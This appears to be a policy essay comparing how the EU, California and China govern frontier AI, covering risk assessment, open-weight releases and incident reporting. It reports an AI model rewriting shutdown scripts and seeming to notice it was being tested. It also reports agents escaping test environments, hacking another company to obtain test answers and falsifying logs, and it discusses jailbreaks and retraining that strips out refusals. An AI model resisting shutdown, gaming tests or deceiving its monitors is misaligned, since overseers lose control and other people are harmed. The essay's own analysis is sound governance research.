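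The required tests don't cover weapons, so they would not detect the example model's skill with lab cultures. They would not detect the shutdown script either, because assessors examine a chatbot's answers, not what an agent does with a computer.

Officials admit that the testing is incomplete. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre called for regular professional tests to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Better tests of guardrails might show how easily someone could get a model to help with a weapon. Wang did not list tests of what a model could do once its guardrails failed.

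### Guidance for developers and for agents

China's Framework goes further than the assessment, but it is only advisory. In version 1.0, TC260 recommended that developers test their models regularly, using both manual and automated methods, and write detailed reports. Version 3.0 gives separate guidance to model developers, application developers, application operators and users. Its principles identify agents that behave uncontrollably as a prominent risk, and call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control.

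Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told Chinese state media that the new approach combines companies' self-assessments, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. If the spot checks covered dangerous capabilities and companies had to take part, the approach would look quite similar to the EU's.

The longest appendix in version 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents. In the body of the text, TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four kinds:

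- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than its task needs.
- **Planning.** The agent misunderstands the goal, drifts away from it, or follows a goal that an attacker has planted.
- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with a tool that the agent calls, or with the data that the tool returns.
- **Memory.** False or poisoned records from earlier tasks lead the agent to bad decisions, or someone extracts private data from them.

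These are mostly ordinary security problems, all of which would concern a bank installing an office agent. But the remedies also help with more dangerous systems. The model in the example can edit its shutdown script only if it has permission to change the file, so strict access limits would prevent the edit, whatever caused the attempt.

The CAC and other departments also issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, described in the text as "implementation opinions" (as translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on China). The guidelines are partly industrial policy, meant to carry out the State Council's plan for spreading AI through the economy and to promote both innovation in agents and their orderly use. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of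 control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

These guidelines clearly cover the shutdown script, since a developer can't intervene or block an agent that has disabled its off switch. They don't cover the biology result, because a model that answers a novice's questions well is doing what its user wants. They also let developers decide how reliable their interventions must be. Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments.

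### What Chinese developers have promised and published

The Chinese industry pledge of July 2025 promises to strengthen the assessment of risks from the misuse of AI in frontier fields. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes this promise and calls it a possible reference to preventing catastrophic misuse. The promise does not commit signatories to a particular test.

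The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published the same month by Shanghai AI Laboratory (a non-profit research institute) and Concordia AI, is much more specific. It sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes, such as lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, and yellow lines as early warnings. When a model comes close to a yellow line, the developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can mean restricting further development or release.

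The framework's tests are less definite than the lines it draws. For biology, it relies on question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which measure hazardous knowledge and skills such as reading laboratory protocols. A high score shows that a model knows a lot, but someone still has to judge whether it lowers the barrier for a real person in a laboratory.

When the laboratory's researchers applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), no model crossed a red line in any of seven risk areas. No model crossed the yellow lines for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the one for persuasion. Those results are well over a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. For version 1.5, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the researchers added 17 difficult scenarios to the cyberattack test and a method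 for patching weaknesses automatically.

Developers themselves have begun to publish more. The most detailed example is DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk, released on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the Code's four risks without radiological and nuclear weapons. "Systemic risk" is also the EU's term. DeepSeek hasn't signed the Code, but its V4-Pro model is close to the EU compute threshold, and a policy like this would be useful if the AI Office asked how the company manages risk. It is hard to know whether DeepSeek published the policy for that reason.

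*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek asks, for each risk, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. L1 models are weaker than the strongest model that anyone can already download, L2 models match or beat that model but fall short of the frontier, and L3 models have reached the frontier. The higher tiers require an analysis of red lines and set stricter conditions for publishing the weights. DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

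When tiers depend on competitors' models, a model's tier can change even if the model does not. A model that scores 60 on a cyberattack test belongs in L2 if the best downloadable model scores 55 and the best closed one 80. If a rival publishes a downloadable model a month later that scores 65, a model identical to the first would fall into L1 and face fewer checks, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. The rationale is that a weaker model adds little risk once people can download a stronger one, which is sensible for a single release but less so for a long series of them. DeepSeek seems to have recognized the problem, since 程 reports that it also records a model's contribution to cumulative risk.

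A committee of at least seven people oversees DeepSeek's policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that its members come from company teams including management, security, legal, model and product, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that separate teams evaluate and release models, and that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits. It also reports that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of how far a top-tier model is from a red line. DeepSeek does promise that each future model card (its name for the technical summary) will list the risks it assessed, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. These items make up most of what a transparency report in California contains.

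DeepSeek had also commissioned an outside evaluation from Concordia AI, which published it in late November. Concordia agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 against its predecessor and three competitors' models, and found that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and downloadable models in all five areas examined. The model could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology benchmarks.

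The results on control and safeguards were worse. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. When attackers adapted their prompts to get round its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk. The version number suggests that the model dates from mid-August, so the evaluation probably appeared about three months after release. An EU signatory would normally need its outside evaluation before release.

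Figures for the whole Chinese industry are scarce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks, none of them Chinese, although Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, had signed the commitments made at the Seoul summit. Z.AI has since written the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), based on the red and yellow lines in the second version of the Shanghai framework. Concordia also runs its own tests on models from 15 developers around the world, including DeepSeek, because, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, developers' self-assessments lack standardisation and independent verification, a criticism that also applies to Western companies.

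### Disclosure or a duty to reduce risk

The best argument for California's approach is that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model is safe enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the speed of technical change. A legislature that set a pass mark in 2025 would probably have chosen a test that is now outdated. In Concordia's shutdown tests, DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the evaluators advised caution in interpreting the results. If a law had banned any model that resisted shutdown more than 20 per cent of the time, the legality of DeepSeek's model would have depended on a figure that the evaluators did not fully trust.

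Disclosure avoids that problem and produces evidence for better rules later, as Brookings argues in its case for SB 53. It also lets outsiders compare companies' frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that these differ in how they define tiers, how often they require testing, how much of a buffer they leave before a threshold, and whether they call for deleting a dangerous model's weights or only pausing development. Anthropic's framework for SB 53, for example, sets out tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, sabotage by models and loss of control. Brookings also asks whether the reports will become boilerplate, which a few more years of filings should show.

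One argument for a duty to reduce risk is that disclosure would not protect the people who would be hurt. Disclosure works well when readers can use it to protect themselves, as an investor does by reading a prospectus and deciding not to invest. The victims of an engineered outbreak would have no dealings with the developer and could not avoid infection by reading a system card. Another argument is that the developer has too little reason to hold back a dangerous model, because it earns the revenue from a release and would bear only a small part of the loss.

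Companies sometimes delay AI development voluntarily. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. But a rival that did not wait could gain two months on Anthropic, and 刘 doubts that companies will always keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. A duty that binds every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

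Such duties also have support outside Europe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its survey of 24 countries found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for mitigating risks and controlling deployment. The report does not represent any government's position, but it suggests that Chinese companies would find the idea familiar.

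In practice the EU and California are closer than the argument implies, because both let the company write its own thresholds. California's attorney general can check whether a company's conduct matches its promises, while the EU's AI Office can also tell a company that its promises are too weak. For irreversible harms, that power seems worth the extra burden, even if the first thresholds are crude. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that the industry's emerging safety practices are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it, which is a good reason not to leave the thresholds entirely to developers.

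The drawback of the EU approach is that signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Brookings is right that California does better on public disclosure. The public knows how often DeepSeek's model rewrote its shutdown scripts because DeepSeek commissioned the test and Concordia published the results. A European company could give the same kind of figure to the AI Office in its model report, and the public might never see it.

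## How models with published weights are treated

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI release strong models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. Most of the duties described so far assume that a developer can monitor its model in use and fix it when something goes wrong, which is no longer true once the weights are public.

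### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can quickly close an abuser's account or tighten a filter. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that developers have much less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once they publish a model's weights. If someone later discovers that the model gives good advice on growing a pathogen, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone with the old one can keep using it. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, describes the risk of misuse from open models' growing cyber abilities as "persistent and irreversible".

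Safeguards also take little computation to remove. Much of a chatbot's caution comes from training it to refuse certain requests, and a little more training can undo this. For a model with 10^11 active parameters that took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, further training on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, a three-millionth of the original. Filters that the company runs on its own servers don't come with the download.

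A developer that publishes its weights can't see how people use the model on their own machines. DeepSeek, for example, can't count these users or read their prompts. A developer with a duty to monitor such use or track incidents therefore has to rely on whatever researchers, journalists and victims report. The EU's Code of Practice makes some allowance for published weights, since a signatory's commitment to protect its weights against theft ends when it publishes them.

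### The case for publishing

In version 3.0 of China's Framework, TC260 noted that the vendor of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, under opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit. Anyone can test a model with published weights, including with its refusals switched off, and the developer can't choose the testers or stop them from publishing their results. Such testing has limits, because the weights don't reveal the training data and nobody can yet read a model's likely behaviour directly from them.

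Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. According to The Straits Times, it did so after more tightly restricted US models proved less useful for the forensic work. Investigators have to handle real attack code, which a cautious closed model may refuse to help with. Moonshot makes a similar argument for open models, saying that users of old software that rarely gets a security review could now inspect it themselves.

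Open models also put pressure on prices. In July 2026, Moonshot priced Kimi K3 well below the premium models it was challenging. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued that US laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitor. He may be right about their motives, but that doesn't affect whether the models are dangerous. Many companies now depend on downloadable models, so restricting them would cost a lot more than it would have in 2023.

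### The EU's exemption and where it stops

The AI Act exempts providers of some open models from certain obligations. Under Article 53, these providers don't have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office or prepare information for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people freely access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A provider outside the EU that meets these conditions also doesn't need a representative in the EU. All exempt providers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training content.

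The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "free and open-source" narrowly. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires special permission above a certain number of users. Charging for the model also rules out the exemption. Many models loosely called open source would fail these tests.

The exemption does not apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Publishing a model can replace much of the documentation, because downstream companies can examine the model itself, but it does not replace a risk assessment. According to Recital 112, early notice to the Commission is especially important for models that a provider plans to release openly, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

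The provider of an open model above the threshold therefore owes all the duties in Article 55. Under the Code, its safeguards must also be robust enough for the way it releases the model, including against people who retrain the model to remove them. Refusal training that 10,000 examples can undo offers little protection once anyone can download the model. Taken seriously, the requirement means the provider would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it can show neither, it shouldn't publish the weights.

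### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission's guidelines set the cutoff for modifiers at a third of the original training compute, which is 6 × 10^24 operations for the model in the earlier example. If a company in Lyon used 7 × 10^24 operations to improve the model's programming ability, it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission. If the company can't find out how much compute the original training took, the guidelines use a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24.

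Removing a model's refusals takes about a millionth of the compute needed to reach that threshold, so whoever does it has none of the duties for general-purpose models, even though they have made the model more dangerous than the company in Lyon has. If they build it into a product, the Act's rules on AI systems may apply, and ordinary criminal law applies if they help an attacker. The original provider is accountable for whether it foresaw the modification and took reasonable precautions.

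The rule is sensible for most modifications, because thousands of businesses adapt open models to their own documents or languages and few of them could produce a risk assessment for a frontier model. But compute measures how much work went into a change rather than what the change does. A supplementary rule could cover anyone who deliberately removes safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks and redistributes the result, however little compute they use. It would be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders, but it would at least apply to companies that do this openly.

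Under China's Interim Measures, whoever offers a generative AI service to the public is responsible for its content, regardless of who trained the model. Companies that build on another developer's model should also use one already filed with the CAC, according to TC260's 2024 document on generative AI services. The CAC can therefore hold the provider of a chatbot in China responsible, but it has no one to hold responsible for a modified copy of a model that a person runs privately or abroad.

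### California's missing exemption

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must issue the same transparency report as one that launches a chatbot.

Smaller open-weight developers avoid the heavier duties because their revenue is below the threshold, and giving a model away helps keep revenue low. If two companies released equally capable models to the same number of people, one selling access and the other giving away the weights, the seller would reach the threshold first. The lighter rules would then apply to the open-weight release, which is harder to reverse.

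California's SB 53 doesn't cover most people who modify open models, because it applies only to those who use more than 10^26 operations themselves. The law excludes risks from publicly available information, but only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss a weapons risk on the grounds that a rival's open model already gives the same advice.

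### China's support and its warnings

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, openness and sharing. Some observers concluded that China would support open releases whatever the risk. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because the second of Xi's four points was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. The Interim Measures also pair development with security. Webster concludes that the government insists on both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

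Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 of TC260's Framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It described how defects in a widely used base model can spread to everything people build on it, and how criminals can more easily train "malicious models" from an open one. The Framework proposed only to strengthen assessment of how such flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

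In version 3.0, TC260 more directly addressed the central problem that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and the developer can't update or repair every copy. But it put this in the same entry as the faults of closed models, as one of two ways safeguards can be unreliable. It did not treat publication as a special danger that needs its own controls.

### Published weights in the draft export catalogue

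China's strongest means of controlling open weights is the draft export catalogue in Announcement No. 48. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部) excluded from it technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A model that anyone can download today would therefore be exempt, however large it is.

New open-source releases of restricted AI technology would need a licence, but the ministry would issue it automatically, more or less as soon as the company applied, according to questions and answers its press office published with the draft. A developer could still publish a model with 2 trillion parameters, but would have to apply first. The state would therefore know about each large release in advance, and could later make the licence less automatic. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, describes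 Beijing as choosing not to stop the release of open models while making clear that it can.

The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies. The draft bans others outright, including technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. A general-purpose model that writes working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) might contain such technology, in which case no licence would be available. It is also unclear how much a company may change a published model before the result counts as new. The public can't learn a model's training methods from its weights, so selling those methods to a foreign company would presumably remain a controlled export.

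### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026, a week after the draft catalogue came out, and published the weights on 4 November. TechNode confirmed in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that anyone could then download the model from Hugging Face and deploy it independently. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

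The new model is K3 with much more post-training, the stage after the initial long training run in which the developer improves a model through reinforcement learning and other methods. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

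Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts at each task to get its own code running on the target. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

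The removal took back about a sixth of the gain over K3. It is probably more durable than a refusal, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skill. But 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot justifies the release by comparing it with closed models. It aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle allows every open release to be more dangerous than the last, as long as closed models advance too.

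No regime required Moonshot to remove the data. The table shows the legal position under each regime, assuming the model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train.

| Regime | Duty before release | What the authorities can do now |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce the cyber risk, by whatever means | Test the weights, demand changes, restrict sale or fine Moonshot |
| California | None | Nothing under SB 53 |
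| China | No binding duty to limit hacking ability | Supervise services in China that use the model; influence the next release |

The EU comes closest. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 required Moonshot to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, and removing training data is a reasonable way to do so. The AI Office could still ask why 81% was acceptable. Because the weights are open, it could also test the model without Moonshot's cooperation. It could order Moonshot to withdraw the model from the EU market, and Moonshot and the main hosting sites might comply, but copies people had already downloaded would remain.

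The model probably falls below California's threshold. Even if heavy post-training had raised its training compute above 10^26 operations, Moonshot's revenue would probably still have made it a smaller developer, required to publish a transparency report but not to follow a framework. A large developer would have had to remove the data only if it had committed to doing so in its own framework.

In China, TC260's advice to keep weapons data out of training was not binding and did not mention cyberattack material. The draft export ban on malicious code came out only a week before the launch, too late to have prompted a change in training, although Moonshot may have known it was coming. The final catalogue should not apply to the weights, since they are already public. Moonshot may also have acted partly because K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a British test environment.

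### Staged release

Under staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own service and publishes the weights later, once it has seen how people use the model or defenders have had time to prepare. Some developers already do this. Moonshot waited 12 days before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, and Z.AI delayed those of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated open models to be four to seven months behind closed ones, so defenders already have some warning.

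However, a delay helps only if someone uses it. A software company can use a strong closed model to find and patch flaws in its products before a comparable open model appears, but a hospital with unsupported software may never get a patch. The argument for delay is much weaker for biological weapons, since nobody can immunize the public against a new pathogen in four months. Staged release suits cyber risk, and a delay of a few months would be more useful than one of 12 days.

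### Tests before release

Another option is to require outside tests before a developer publishes the weights. The testers would have to examine the model with its refusals removed and after hostile retraining, because an attacker would use that version. Governments can do at least some of this work quickly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot launched K3. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The testers concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

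A pre-release test measures a model only as it is on the day of the test. For example, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built from K3 with more post-training, scored 81% on the company's exploit test about three months after K3 scored 33.3%. Even a careful test of K3 before release would have missed most of that improvement, and another well-funded group could do something similar with K3's public weights. Testers can leave a safety margin for future improvement, but a margin large enough to cover gains like these would block many harmless models.

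Even so, testing seems the most useful of the options, because it happens before developers publish the weights, which can't be undone. The EU already requires evaluation for open models with systemic risk. California has no such requirement for smaller developers, and China has none for any developer.

### Duties on hosts

Regulators could also place duties on the companies that store and run open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model on a site such as Hugging Face is whoever uploaded it, not the site. A new rule could require such sites to take down models stripped of safeguards, or to record who downloads the most capable ones. Regulators could also require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who run them.

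Storage sites are a poor place to intervene because a file removed from one site can reappear on another or pass directly between users. Requiring download records would also burden researchers, while attackers could get a copy elsewhere. Rules on cloud computing are more promising for very large models. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, which is more than the combined chip memory of two servers, each with eight high-end 141-gigabyte chips. Many users will therefore have to rent the hardware. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The same is probably true of duties on hosts. An attacker could avoid a check on rented computing by distilling the large model into one that fits on a single machine, or by renting from a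 provider in a country without the rule.

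## When and to whom incidents must be reported

A company can see when a model it runs goes wrong, but a regulator usually has to wait for the company to report the incident or for an outsider to notice it. The EU and California require developers of frontier models to report some incidents. China has very short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents in general, and its emergency plans mention AI, but it has no known reporting duty specific to frontier models.

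| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and the Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| California: SB 53 | Any of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, any appropriate authority, such as the police | Yearly anonymised summary, starting in January 2027 |
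| China: cybersecurity incident rules | Serious damage to networks, systems or data | 4 hours for most companies; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | No general duty to publish |
| China: Interim Measures | Unlawful output, or a user's illegal activity | No fixed number of days | The competent authorities | No duty to publish |
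| China: emergency guidelines for generative AI | Ten kinds of security incident in four grades | None that binds developers | No binding duty to report | No duty to publish |

### The EU's deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. An incident is serious if the model contributes, directly or indirectly, to a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

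The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), converts "undue delay" into a number of days:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights out of secure storage, whether by a thief or by the model;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties.

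A power cut must be reported sooner than a death, probably because the authorities may still be able to stop a cyberattack or infrastructure failure from spreading, whereas it can take time to establish that a model contributed to a death.

The deadline runs from the day the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. If a hospital network failed on 1 March and the company found out on 20 March that its model had probably written the attack code, the five-day report would be due on 25 March. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model, and what the company has done or wants the authorities to do. The company then updates it at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it sends a final report that analyses the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards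 that failed.

Signatories also have to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies how to report problems. These outside sources matter most for open-weight models, because their developers have no logs of how people use downloaded copies.

The Code is less clear about which incidents count. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. For example, an agent might break into a company's server and copy technical files without damaging anything. The Code includes cyberattacks in its five-day category, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, and the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A provider could therefore argue that a break-in without serious harm needs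 no report. The AI Office could reply that the cyberattack category would then add almost nothing to the others. The AI Office has the better argument, but a company's lawyers might well advise waiting to report.

### California's four kinds of incident

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
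- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

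A single injury is enough to make a loss of control reportable, but many incidents that injure no one need not be reported. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the state, the developer would not have to report it to Cal OES until someone was hurt. Under the Code, the developer would have to report the same theft within five days. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly different definition that includes weight thefts that damage property, so the drafters had evidently considered harm other than injury.

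The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be a police force rather than Cal OES. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so an agent that is about to cause its first injury is covered only if it has also deceived its developer. In practice, the rule will mostly cover incidents that have already hurt someone and could hurt more people.

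A California report can also be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the model was in internal use. The developer may amend it later but doesn't have to, and the law doesn't require an analysis of the cause. Frontier developers of every size must report, although only large ones face a fine for failing to.

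The public will see little of these incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The Attorney General and Cal OES may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for Cal OES's first annual summary, which must be anonymous and aggregated. Because so few companies train models above 10^26 operations, a summary of one or two incidents would be hard to keep anonymous, and officials may leave out most of the detail.

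### China's incident rules and emergency plans

China's general rules for cybersecurity incidents set the shortest deadlines. Under CAC measures in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a relatively serious incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The rules cover damage to networks, systems and data, whatever the cause. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agent broke into a bank's network, the bank would have to report the attack. It is much less clear whether the laboratory would have to report it too, because the damage would be on someone else's network.

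China's Interim Measures for generative AI services add a duty that has no close equivalent in the EU or California. A provider that finds unlawful output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report people who use the service for illegal activity. A chatbot company that caught somebody trying to make a pathogen would therefore have to tell the government, while SB 53 would not require a report unless the attempt led to a catastrophe. The Chinese duty concerns users and content, but doesn't mention a model that evades its developer's control.

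China's emergency planning treats AI as a possible source of disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* traces this to an April 2025 Politburo study session where Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The National Emergency Response Plan, released that February, had already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. Being on the list means that officials should prepare, but it gives developers no specific duties.

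TC260's emergency response guidelines for generative AI services, issued in final form in September 2025, are advisory, like the Framework, but more practical. They use ten incident categories from an existing cybersecurity standard and cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and hidden back doors. They recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and they follow the four phases of China's emergency law: preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

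*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* concludes that China has incident reporting but that its preparations to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped. It recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance. These would also help with reporting, because a developer can't raise an alarm about a dangerous model without an agreed definition of a dangerous result.

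### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in an internal cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and some falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. The company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

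OpenAI then gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate. Their report, published in late August, covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore got a careful account of what the agents did but learned very little about what OpenAI knew and when, which is the information a reporting deadline depends on.

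Cal OES decided that SB 53 had not required a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". This is plainly right for three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but the law does not require a report for loss of control alone.

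Whether the incident falls under the deception category is harder to decide. The agents falsified logs, which looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. They did so during an evaluation, but SB 53 excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would deceive their own company. Mission Local describes the law more simply, as covering incidents outside an evaluation. The stronger reason for not reporting is that the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that an attack to steal test answers doesn't demonstrate this. An official could reply that hundreds of agents attacking another company and hiding it is the kind of evidence the legislature had in mind. The company decides first, so its reading will usually prevail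 unless the Attorney General challenges it. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

SB 53's definitions also leave it unclear whether a model still in training is covered. The law covers a developer from the first day of a large training run, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could argue that an unfinished model doesn't count yet, however capable it already is. The legislature also wrote in its findings that incident reporting helps to monitor AI "post-deployment", and in this case the agents were still in the laboratory.

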